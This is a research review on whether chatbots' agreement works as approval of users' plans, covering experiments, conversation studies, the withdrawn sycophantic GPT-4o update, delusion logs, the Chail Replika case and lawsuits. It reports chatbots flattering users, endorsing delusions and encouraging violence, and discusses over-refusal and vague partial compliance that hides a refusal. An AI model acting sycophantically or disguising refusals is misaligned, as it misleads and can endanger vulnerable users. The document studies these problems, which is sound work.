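Students cheated about three times as much with the form as on a call with a person, and using a recorded human voice barely reduced the cheating. Cohn and colleagues think people worry less about their image when they report to a machine. In support of this, 20.9% of students who used a machine reported eight or more successes, compared with 8.4% of those who dealt with a person and 5.5% expected from honest reports. In a separate survey, 156 people imagined reporting to a person and to a recorded voice, and they expected to care much less about the experimenter's opinion with the recording (by about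 1.5 standard deviations).

Machines don't always have this effect. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) cites two studies in which people cheated less around a robot or a digital avatar, at least under some conditions. People may care about a machine's approval if it seems to be watching them, and a chatbot that discusses a plan in detail is more like an observer than an online form is.

The two explanations predict different reactions to a machine's reply. If people take the machine's approval seriously, an approving reply should affect them differently from a neutral reply or no reply. But if they don't see the machine as a judge, its opinion should hardly matter, and its disapproval shouldn't bother them.

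The coin-tossing experiment can't separate these explanations because neither the form nor the recording reacted to what students reported. The warning-label experiment can't either, since every participant talked to an approving chatbot. Study 2b is more useful because replies labelled as AI changed people's judgements of their own conduct, which is hard to explain if people ignore a machine's verdict. But the replies also contained arguments, and people can accept an argument from a source whose approval they don't care about.

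Fogg and Nass come closer to testing praise alone, because their flattery carried no information. It still raised people's opinion of their own work, which supports the idea that a machine's approval matters, but the result is small, old and about performance on a task.

The missing test of the approval route is to ask users what their colleagues would think of the plan, which would also separate these two explanations. An employee who feels free only because a chatbot doesn't judge should expect as much disapproval from colleagues as before, while one who takes the chatbot's reply as a sign of what people accept should expect less. Leib and colleagues' appropriateness ratings are weak evidence for the second explanation.

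Both explanations could be true of the same person at different times. In a second experiment, Cohn and colleagues let new participants choose between a call and the online form after a first round of coin tosses. Participants were about 4 percentage points more likely to choose the form for each extra success they had reported in the first round. If chatbots attract people in the same way, those with the most doubtful plans may be especially likely to consult an assistant instead of a colleague, and then receive a reply they can read as approval.

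## What do real conversations and court cases show?

Outside experiments, people choose whether to talk to a chatbot, about what and for how long, and some talk for months. Records of ordinary use can therefore reveal rare and serious harm that a short experiment would miss, but they can't show what the same people would have done without the chatbot.

### Signs of regret in 1.5 million conversations

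*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, which makes Claude, analysed 1.5 million conversations from Claude's consumer service between 12 and 19 December 2025. To protect privacy, AI models read the conversations. One discarded those with little bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. Its ratings were within one step of a human's more than 95% of the time, which is a lenient test on a four-step scale.

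The researchers looked for conversations that might lead users to form false beliefs, make value judgements that weren't really their own, or act against their own values. Because transcripts rarely reveal what someone values, the main ratings measure only the potential for each kind of distortion. The researchers then searched for signs that distortion had happened, such as regret or actions based on a false belief.

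| | Beliefs | Value judgements | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as severe potential | Claude confirms a delusion or invents information | The user systematically leaves moral judgements to Claude | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life |
| Conversations with severe potential | 0.076% | Less than 0.076% | Less than 0.076% |
| Conversations with signs that it happened | 0.048% | None found | 0.018% |

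These rates imply about 720 conversations with signs of distorted beliefs and 270 with signs of distorted actions. The true numbers are probably higher, because a user who regrets something has no particular reason to return to the chat and say so.

In a typical case of distorted action, a user sent a partner, relative or ex a message that Claude had drafted, then regretted it. "It wasn't me," users wrote. These cases are weak evidence about acquiescence, because many of the users had asked Claude what to say rather than presenting a plan of their own.

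The cases involving false beliefs are more relevant. Where Claude risked distorting users' beliefs, it mostly did so by validating what they already thought, and seldom by making things up. For example, some users suspected that someone was watching them or were convinced that they had a divine mission. Claude agreed, and they built on its agreement. Some then ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators, and most expressed no regret. But most users in these conversations were actively seeking validation, and someone convinced of a conspiracy may confront a neighbour whatever a chatbot replies.

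The study would probably have missed the employee with the invented taxi rides. The first model also removed conversations in which users showed malicious intent, which might include a plan to cheat an employer. Even if the conversation had stayed in, an employee who sees nothing wrong with padding claims would not be acting against their own values by doing so. A single transcript seldom shows whether a chatbot's replies helped form that view.

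### Thumbs up, and an update that OpenAI withdrew

Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of distortion got a larger share of thumbs-up than average. The share was well below average when there were signs that users had acted against their values, but above average when users had apparently adopted a false belief, presumably because they didn't know it was false.

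People who rate a conversation are not typical users, and nobody knows how they would have rated a less agreeable reply. Still, the pattern suggests that a company could make its chatbot worse by training it on these ratings.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic. OpenAI said the updated model had flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. It attributed the problem to several training changes that had each seemed beneficial on their own. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI thought had weakened the main reward that kept sycophancy in check. Trials with a small share of users had suggested that people liked the update, but some expert testers had felt that its behaviour was slightly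 off.

OpenAI's account covers the model's replies and how people rated them, which makes the episode good evidence that approval ratings can reward too much agreement. The account doesn't cover what users did afterward, so it isn't evidence that the agreement changed anyone's conduct.

Training on human preferences does not necessarily have this result. Sharma and colleagues used 360 invented prompts, designed to get a chatbot to take over users' judgement, to test a model that Anthropic uses to score replies. Picking the highest-scoring replies did not increase or reduce this behaviour much.

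### Nineteen people with delusions

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied the most severe cases in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*. They collected 391,562 messages from the chat histories of 19 people who, by their own or their families' account, had suffered psychological harm. All of the logs contained signs of delusional thinking. Some people believed they had made a breakthrough in physics, and others believed their chatbot was conscious. One of the 19 died by suicide.

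An AI model labelled the messages. On average across the 19 people, 65% of the chatbot's messages affirmed or encouraged the user, 37.5% attributed great significance to the user or their ideas, and 29.4% endorsed a delusional belief, compared with 15.5% of the users' messages. The chatbots may therefore have done more than agree, although their messages were probably longer and so more likely to include such a claim.

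These figures are rough. In a check of 560 messages, human readers agreed with only 61% of the AI model's labels. They agreed with 9 of 12 labels for delusions, but only 3 of 10 for messages that supposedly helped a user towards violence. The paper also gives two rates for how often chatbots encouraged users who had expressed violent thoughts, 17% in the text and 33% in a chart. Neither figure is reliable enough to use, especially as most of the violent messages seem to have come from two people.

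One case shows how a chatbot can give a user a false belief and then approve the plan that follows from it. A chatbot's mistaken explanation of physics led a user to think they had invented a way to see into the future. When the user decided to notify space agencies, the chatbot flattered them. A friend who knew some physics might have objected at either point.

The logs can't establish that agreement caused the delusions, because Moore and colleagues had no logs from people who used chatbots heavily and stayed well. If those people also receive affirmation in 65% of messages, affirmation alone doesn't explain why these 19 users became delusional. The simulations by Chandra and colleagues suggest that agreement could mislead even a perfect reasoner, but they don't show whether it misled these users.

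About 81% of the messages for which the model is known came from GPT-4o. The withdrawn update can't account for most of them, since it was live for only days and the logs with dates cover between 346 and 1,006 days each. *DelusionEval* (2026) tested models by having them continue 677 conversation histories from the transcripts of 18 people who reported delusional spirals. Current chatbots still showed behaviours associated with such spirals. No new users took part, so the test is evidence only about the chatbots' replies.

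### What users say about flattery

Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, searched a large Reddit forum about ChatGPT for posts related to sycophancy, collecting 3,600 posts and 140,416 comments from July to December 2025. About 9.5% of the discussion expressed negative feelings about sycophantic behaviour and 10.0% expressed positive ones. The researchers estimated these shares by counting words from a list, which can easily count sarcasm as praise. Some people said that validation had helped them through trauma or isolation.

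One user said they had been sure a project would succeed because ChatGPT had praised it. After learning that the praise was indiscriminate, the user lost confidence and abandoned the project. This is one of the few accounts in which both a person's confidence and their conduct changed when the approval lost its value. It fits the idea that people treat agreement as evidence, since the user had taken the praise as information about the project's prospects. The account gives no sign that the user ever wondered whether other people would find the project acceptable.

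Another user, who has health anxiety, complained that ChatGPT kept the anxiety going by giving illness statistics without questioning the requests. The harm didn't depend on the answers conveying approval, since the user already knew that asking for the figures was a bad idea.

About 8% of the discussion concerned custom instructions for making ChatGPT less agreeable, and some people said they skipped the compliments. Such users may be less easily influenced than most, but we can't tell this from the forum, because people who never notice flattery don't complain about it, and those who do notice may misjudge its effect on them. Their memories can also be unreliable. One user recalled that GPT-4o had been objective in April 2025 and became too agreeable only after May, although OpenAI withdrew its most notorious update in April.

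### A plan older than the chatbot

On Christmas Day 2021, the police arrested Jaswant Singh Chail, then 19, in the private grounds of Windsor Castle. He was armed and told an officer he was there to kill the Queen. He had spent much of that month talking to Sarai, an AI companion he had created on the app Replika. Chail pleaded guilty to three offences, and in October 2023 a judge sentenced him to nine years' custody, to begin in a psychiatric hospital. *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (2023) sets out the evidence.

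The chatbot sometimes went along with Chail and sometimes objected:

| December 2021 | What Chail wrote | How the chatbot replied |
|---|---|---|
| 11th | He would probably die achieving his purpose | It wanted to prevent that, and his purpose was to live |
| 13th | Was he mad, delusional or insecure? | It did not think so |
| 22nd | Could he go after his target earlier than planned? | That would be all right |
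| 24th | He would die the next day | It would never let that happen, but they would be united in death |

The judge found that Chail had conceived the plan earlier in 2021, before he became psychotic. Chail had also bought his weapon by the time he joined Replika on 2 December, so the chatbot can't have given him the idea. It is less certain whether it strengthened his resolve. One psychiatrist considered him particularly vulnerable to the encouragement the chatbot appeared to have given him, and another thought its supportive replies may have reinforced his intentions. The judge recorded both opinions but did not himself find that the chatbot's encouragement had contributed to the offences.

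He did find that Chail gave up because he remembered the chatbot's reply that his purpose was to live. That finding rests largely on what Chail told the police two months later. If it is right, the chatbot's clearest effect on his conduct came from an objection it had made two weeks before he gave up.

The case gives little support to the middle step of the endorsement hypothesis, because Chail doesn't seem to have concluded that other people would find his plan acceptable. In his journal, he apologised for what he was going to do and wrote that he was still not a good person, partly because he was trying to kill a 95-year-old woman. The chatbot may have influenced him more through his expectation of being with Sarai after death, which he later described as quite a big motivation. He also wrote that he had lied to almost everyone except Sarai, so hardly anyone else had a chance to object.

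### The suits against OpenAI

The cases against OpenAI had not reached findings like these by late 2026. Lawyers filed seven suits in November 2025, with allegations that included dependency, delusions and suicide. There were 33 coordinated suits in San Francisco by 1 December 2026, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that state governments have also sued OpenAI, Florida in June and eight more states on 14 October. The eight states mainly accuse the company of claiming its products were safe when they were harmful. They allege, among other things, that ChatGPT promoted, assisted or failed to discourage violence and suicide, and they cite the chatbot's sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI manipulates users to keep them engaged. The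 states may be able to prove that the safety claims were misleading without proving that the chatbot's agreement changed what any particular user did.

The private suits depend more on individual users' stories, and not all are about acquiescence. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents several of the plaintiffs, describes the case of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died by suicide. His family alleges that ChatGPT, unprompted, led him into philosophical conversations that convinced him that life was suffering. If so, the chatbot introduced the idea rather than just going along with it. Two other plaintiffs, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, allege that months of manipulation by ChatGPT made them psychotic.

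Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes another suit, in which the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that was keeping her alive. If she had already decided to reduce it, ChatGPT acquiesced in a dangerous plan and made it easier to carry out, but if ChatGPT suggested the reduction, the case is about bad advice rather than acquiescence. A full transcript might show who first proposed the reduction, but not whether she would have gone ahead if ChatGPT had objected.

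## How can an assistant help without seeming to approve?

A chatbot that writes up the employee's two invented taxi rides helps with the claim and may also seem to approve of it. Writing the entries without comment is only one of the possible replies:

| Kind of reply | What the employee reads |
|---|---|
| Silent help | Two neatly worded taxi entries |
| Help with a reservation | The entries, and "Finance would probably treat these as false, since the rides didn't happen" |
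| Question that names the problem | "Would finance still pay this if they knew there were no taxis?" |
| Other people's perspectives | How the clerk who approves claims, or colleagues who pay their own tips, might see it |
| Refusal | "I can't write up rides that didn't happen, but I can help you ask for the tips back" |

No published experiment appears to have compared all five. The evidence on each comes from different tasks, and most of it concerns what people thought of the assistant, not what they did next.

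### Silent help

In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 480 people put requests to chatbots while imagining either a harmless or a malicious motive. For instance, some imagined wanting classic jokes for a coffee-table book, and others imagined wanting jokes they could rework to offend people. Participants preferred full help whatever the motive, so a developer guided by satisfaction ratings has little reason to make an assistant object to bad plans.

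Training a model to take no position may not stop it from seeming to approve. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* describes training Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to be neutral. On statements describing harmful behaviour, the neutral model clearly endorsed or criticised the action in only 0.6% of its replies. It still often accepted the user's framing and validated their feelings. When a user admitted to cheating on a girlfriend they didn't really love, the model told them their feelings were valid and did not address the cheating. No users rated these replies, but someone looking for reassurance could easily find it in them.

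### Help with a reservation

An assistant can help the user and still state a reservation. The reservation's effect may depend heavily on its wording, as Cox, Wester and van Berkel (2026) found in *Polite But Boring?*, a study of 158 Americans. Participants imagined having adopted a goal, such as eating better after a diagnosis of high blood pressure. They then told a chatbot about a plan that went against it, such as a fast-food dinner. As in the employee's case, the reaction came after the plan.

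The chatbot always objected, in one of three styles. In the direct style, it told people what not to do and what to do instead. In the polite style, it suggested the alternative as something to consider. In the "leaky" style, it let slip a blunt opinion and then corrected it, often saying "um" and "I mean". Participants rated the messages on seven-point scales and described in their own words how the reply had affected their plan.

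| | Direct | Polite | Leaky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 2.45 | 1.73 | 2.39 |
| Feeling that the message threatened their freedom | 2.75 | 2.00 | 2.83 |
| Persuasiveness | 2.62 | 3.44 | 3.00 |
| Answers describing no effect on the plan | 52% | 27% | 40% |
| Answers describing an intention to change it | 11% | 33% | 22% |

After a directly worded message, one participant wanted to watch television "just to spite the algorithm", even though they knew the advice was right. The polite style worked best, although some people found it bland and forgettable.

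The gap between the styles may be partly due to their content, since the polite messages often included a reason, such as a smaller carbon footprint, while the direct ones were only commands. The plans were also imaginary, and the chatbot was reminding people of a goal they had supposedly chosen, whereas the employee may have no such goal. Because no group met a chatbot that went along with the plan, we can't tell from the experiment whether a blunt objection is worse than none.

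Cox and colleagues did not ask whether people took the polite chatbot to approve of their plan. An assistant can word an objection kindly and still make it clear, though a user could miss one that is too gentle. Isley and colleagues showed 200 people replies telling Reddit posters that they were in the wrong, and asked them to compare these with rewrites that gave the same verdict but acknowledged the poster's view. Rewriting human comments this way raised their quality ratings by 1.50 points out of seven, and participants thought posters would be more likely to listen. For replies written by AI models, the gain was only 0.13 points, probably because the originals already acknowledged the poster's view more than human comments did. The participants were judging other people's quarrels, so the experiment doesn't show whether the posters would have listened.

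Asking a model to be kinder can also change its verdict. To measure this, Isley and colleagues gave models each quarrel twice, once as told by the user and once in the third person. A model scored 1 if it blamed the user less when the user told the story, 0 if it blamed the user more, and 0.5 if the blame was the same. An average of 0.5 means the model does not systematically favour the person it is talking to.

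| Instruction | Claude Sonnet 5 | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Reply more receptively | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Write a reply, then rephrase it receptively without changing the judgement | 0.48 | 0.50 |

A chatbot that tries to judge the employee's plan and be nice about it at the same time may wrongly conclude that the claim is a grey area. This is less likely if it first decides that the entries would be false and then chooses a gentle way to say so.

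### A question about the acceptable options

In the robot experiments, asking which computer to knock over made the robot seem willing to knock one over. Jackson and Williams designed a method that prevents a robot from asking such questions. When a command is ambiguous, the software follows these steps:

1. It lists every plausible reading of the command.
2. It makes a temporary copy of its model of the world and simulates carrying out each reading there.
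3. It drops any reading that would involve something forbidden or impossible, and records why.
4. If several readings remain, the robot asks which of those the person meant. If only one remains, the robot announces that it is assuming that one and goes ahead. If none remain, it explains what is wrong with each.

The demonstration used a simulated robot that could see two notebooks, a plastic vase and a fragile vase. Its rules forbade it to destroy anything or to fetch the fragile vase. When told to get "the notebook", it asked whether the person meant the red or the green one. When told to get "the vase", it assumed the person meant the plastic one and explained that it wasn't allowed to fetch the other. When told to destroy "the notebook", it didn't ask which one and refused to destroy either, so it gave no impression that it might destroy one of them.

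The cash-box experiment, with 80 participants, tested this last kind of reply. People who saw the robot refuse rated the theft as less permissible than people who saw it ask "green or red?" They also rated the robot as more intelligent (a Bayes factor of 798) and its reply as more appropriate (7,691). But the participants were watching someone else's request being refused, and people may judge a refusal less generously when the request is their own. The experiment also didn't test the method's more distinctive feature, a question that offers only acceptable options.

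The method has practical limits. A command as vague as "Take the thing to the place" can have thousands of readings, too many to simulate. A robot that picks the only acceptable reading may still be wrong, because the person may have meant a third vase that it can't see. The method also needs a list of what is forbidden, which is harder to write for office life than for tasks involving vases.

A chatbot could use this idea if the employee had also taken one real taxi and asked for help with "the taxi entries". It could write up the real ride and explain that it was leaving out the two invented ones. If the employee asks only for the invented rides, the request has no acceptable reading, but the chatbot can still ask about an acceptable goal, such as getting reimbursed for the tips.

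### Other people's perspectives

*Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* proposes a method that trains a model to consider the people a plan affects. The model first lists those people and keeps the three most relevant. When a researcher asked about having an AI write peer reviews, the model kept the papers' authors, the person overseeing the reviews and the researcher's partner.

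The model then drafts ten replies, some from the affected people's points of view. A frozen copy of the model plays the user and each affected person, and vetoes any reply whose stance that person could not accept. Training then makes the vetoed replies less likely and the others more likely, without any human labeling.

After training, Qwen3-8B endorsed 3.4% of harmful statements, down from 34.4%. In quarrels where Reddit had judged the poster to be in the wrong, it sided with the poster in 34.1% of replies, down from 75.0%. It also took a clear position on 85.5% of the harmful statements, up from 15.7%, which leaves far fewer ambiguous replies that a user could take as approval.

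The training also led to some unfair criticism. When Reddit had sided with the poster, the trained model blamed the poster more often than the untrained one did. Some models began replying as if they were one of the affected people, complaining of hurt feelings, until the researchers added another round of training. The researchers tested only the models' replies, not how users reacted to them.

A chatbot that offers several perspectives without taking a side may have little effect. In Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments, people who used a neutral chatbot of this kind blamed the other party about as much as people who used the sycophantic one. If this result carries over, telling the employee how a finance clerk might see the claim would work better if the chatbot added that the clerk would be right.

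### Refusal

A refusal shows disapproval most clearly, but users like it least. Zheng and colleagues found that partial compliance, which gives general information without usable details, reduced negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. But they defined it as a deliberately vague reply that seems cooperative and never mentions refusing. The employee might get general advice on taxi claims and conclude that the chatbot had no objection. If people are less annoyed because they don't notice the refusal, partial compliance is a poor way to avoid seeming to approve.

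Open refusals also vary in how much they annoy people. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) summarises research in which people found brief denials more frustrating and less useful than denials that gave them information or pointed them elsewhere. It also cites evidence of "blind refusal", in which models decline to help people evade a rule even when the rule is unjust or absurd. A rule against reimbursing tips might be bad, and the employee could reasonably want help challenging it.

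Explaining a refusal helps only if refusals are rare. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), explanations raised satisfaction with infrequent refusals from 1.23 to 1.91, but did not raise it when refusals were frequent. The AI refused by saying it was unable to answer, so people might react differently to a moral objection.

Tone also matters. Jackson and Williams cite their 2019 work with a colleague, in which robots became less likeable if the politeness of a refusal didn't fit the seriousness of the request. An assistant refusing a request about two small taxi rides should therefore sound less severe than it would if the request involved a serious crime. But Cox and colleagues cite research by Mott and others suggesting that people generally prefer robots to refuse inappropriate requests directly and formally.

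This seems to contradict the experiment on dinner plans, but a robot that refuses an order is talking about its own actions, while the chatbot in that experiment was telling people what to do. The employee's chatbot could be direct about what it won't write and polite about what the employee should do instead.

Jackson and Williams cite Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz's 2014 work on robotic displays of protest and distress as evidence that robots can be quite persuasive. But distress is a questionable model for chatbots. A person might give in out of sympathy without coming to think their plan is wrong, and a chatbot that acted upset over an employee's expense claim would be manipulating the employee.

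People may also trust a moral objection less when it comes from a machine. *I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors* (Starr, Malle and Williams, 2021) reports an online experiment, based on a runaway-train dilemma, in which people trusted a human adviser's morals more than a robot's (4.55 versus 3.66 on a scale from 0 to 7).

### Do users punish a less agreeable assistant?

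In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave GPT-5.4-mini four sets of instructions. One prioritised accuracy over agreement, one was mildly sycophantic, one strongly so, and one left the model as it was. In one experiment, 200 people discussed topics such as a four-day working week with one of these assistants. In another, 198 people used one for feedback on emails they had written. The table also shows how often each assistant answered correctly after a simulated user had repeatedly challenged it.

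| Instructions | Correct under pressure | Discussions that changed the user's opinion | Discussions that lowered the user's confidence | Gain in email quality (0 to 5 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 81.9% | 36.1% | 13.9% | 0.34 |
| None | 59.6% | 37.7% | 3.6% | 0.29 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | 35.7% | 7.0% | 0.32 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | 38.9% | 9.7% | 0.24 |

Users rated the accurate assistant lower than the unmodified model on five-point scales, by 0.78 points on respect, 0.64 on satisfaction and 0.52 on trust. Making the assistant more sycophantic than the unmodified model did not detectably improve its ratings. A company therefore has little to gain from making its assistant more flattering, but may lose some goodwill by making it less so.

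People may have rated the accurate assistant lower partly because of its tone, since the instructions changed its tone as well as how much it agreed with users. On a separate test, it validated users in 50% of its replies, compared with 78% for the unmodified model. The ratings also don't show whether people would have stopped using it.

The lower ratings also didn't come with much visible change in users. Users changed their opinions about as often with every assistant, and the differences in email quality could easily be due to chance. Discussions with the accurate assistant did lower users' confidence more often than those with the unmodified model, but the overall difference among the four assistants fell just short of significance after correction for multiple tests. An employee who became less sure about the claim might still file it.

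### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic trains Claude on a document describing how it should behave, which *Claude's new constitution* introduced in January 2026. In that document, *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith describe flattery as corrosive and moralising as disrespectful. They want Claude to avoid even white lies, so it shouldn't call the employee's plan smart just to be pleasant. But they also don't want it to lecture people who haven't asked for ethical guidance, add needless warnings or assume bad intentions.

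They also cover choices that Claude would not make itself. If a programmer wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can voice its concerns but should then try to fix it the programmer's way. This principle applies to decisions within the user's "own life and purview". That includes a risky career change but not the padded claim, which takes an employer's money. When Claude declines all or part of a task, it should say so, though it doesn't have to explain why. This rules out the vague partial help that people in the refusal experiment found quite acceptable.

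OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls its formal framework for model behaviour. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an August update clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. The employee may be relying on such a premise. If the employer does cover tips, the assistant could remove the excuse for inventing the rides by pointing this out, without moralising.

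### Paternalism or misleading silence?

An adult who asks for help with wording has not asked for a moral opinion. One participant who had received the direct messages about everyday choices wrote, "I don't want a technological parent." This complaint is strongest when a plan affects only the user, and weaker for the padded claim, where someone else pays and has no say in the conversation. Constant reservations would also defeat their purpose, because people take warnings less seriously after repeated false alarms.

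If users take silence as approval, an assistant that never lies can still give them a false impression of what it would endorse. This is the case against silence, even though Askell and Carlsmith count it as honest for Claude to keep its opinions to itself. It is uncertain how often silence misleads users this way, because the robot experiments did not test silent help.

Objecting more reliably would only partly solve this, because users would then have more reason to take the assistant's silence as a good sign, as with the strict and lenient aids in the earlier example. When the assistant missed a bad plan, its silence would mislead them more.

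An assistant could reduce this risk by saying exactly what it has checked, for example, "I've only worked on the wording, not on whether your company allows this." On Walker's account of conversation, a speaker infers acceptance only by default, so a sentence like this should cancel the inference. It might work better than a general warning above the chat, which lowered people's trust but didn't reliably change how they judged their own conduct. Researchers would need to test this.

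Such a sentence suits a claim the chatbot can't check. It would do little good here, because the employee has already said the rides never happened. If the chatbot refuses to write up the rides but offers to ask for the tips back, the employee loses nothing they were entitled to.
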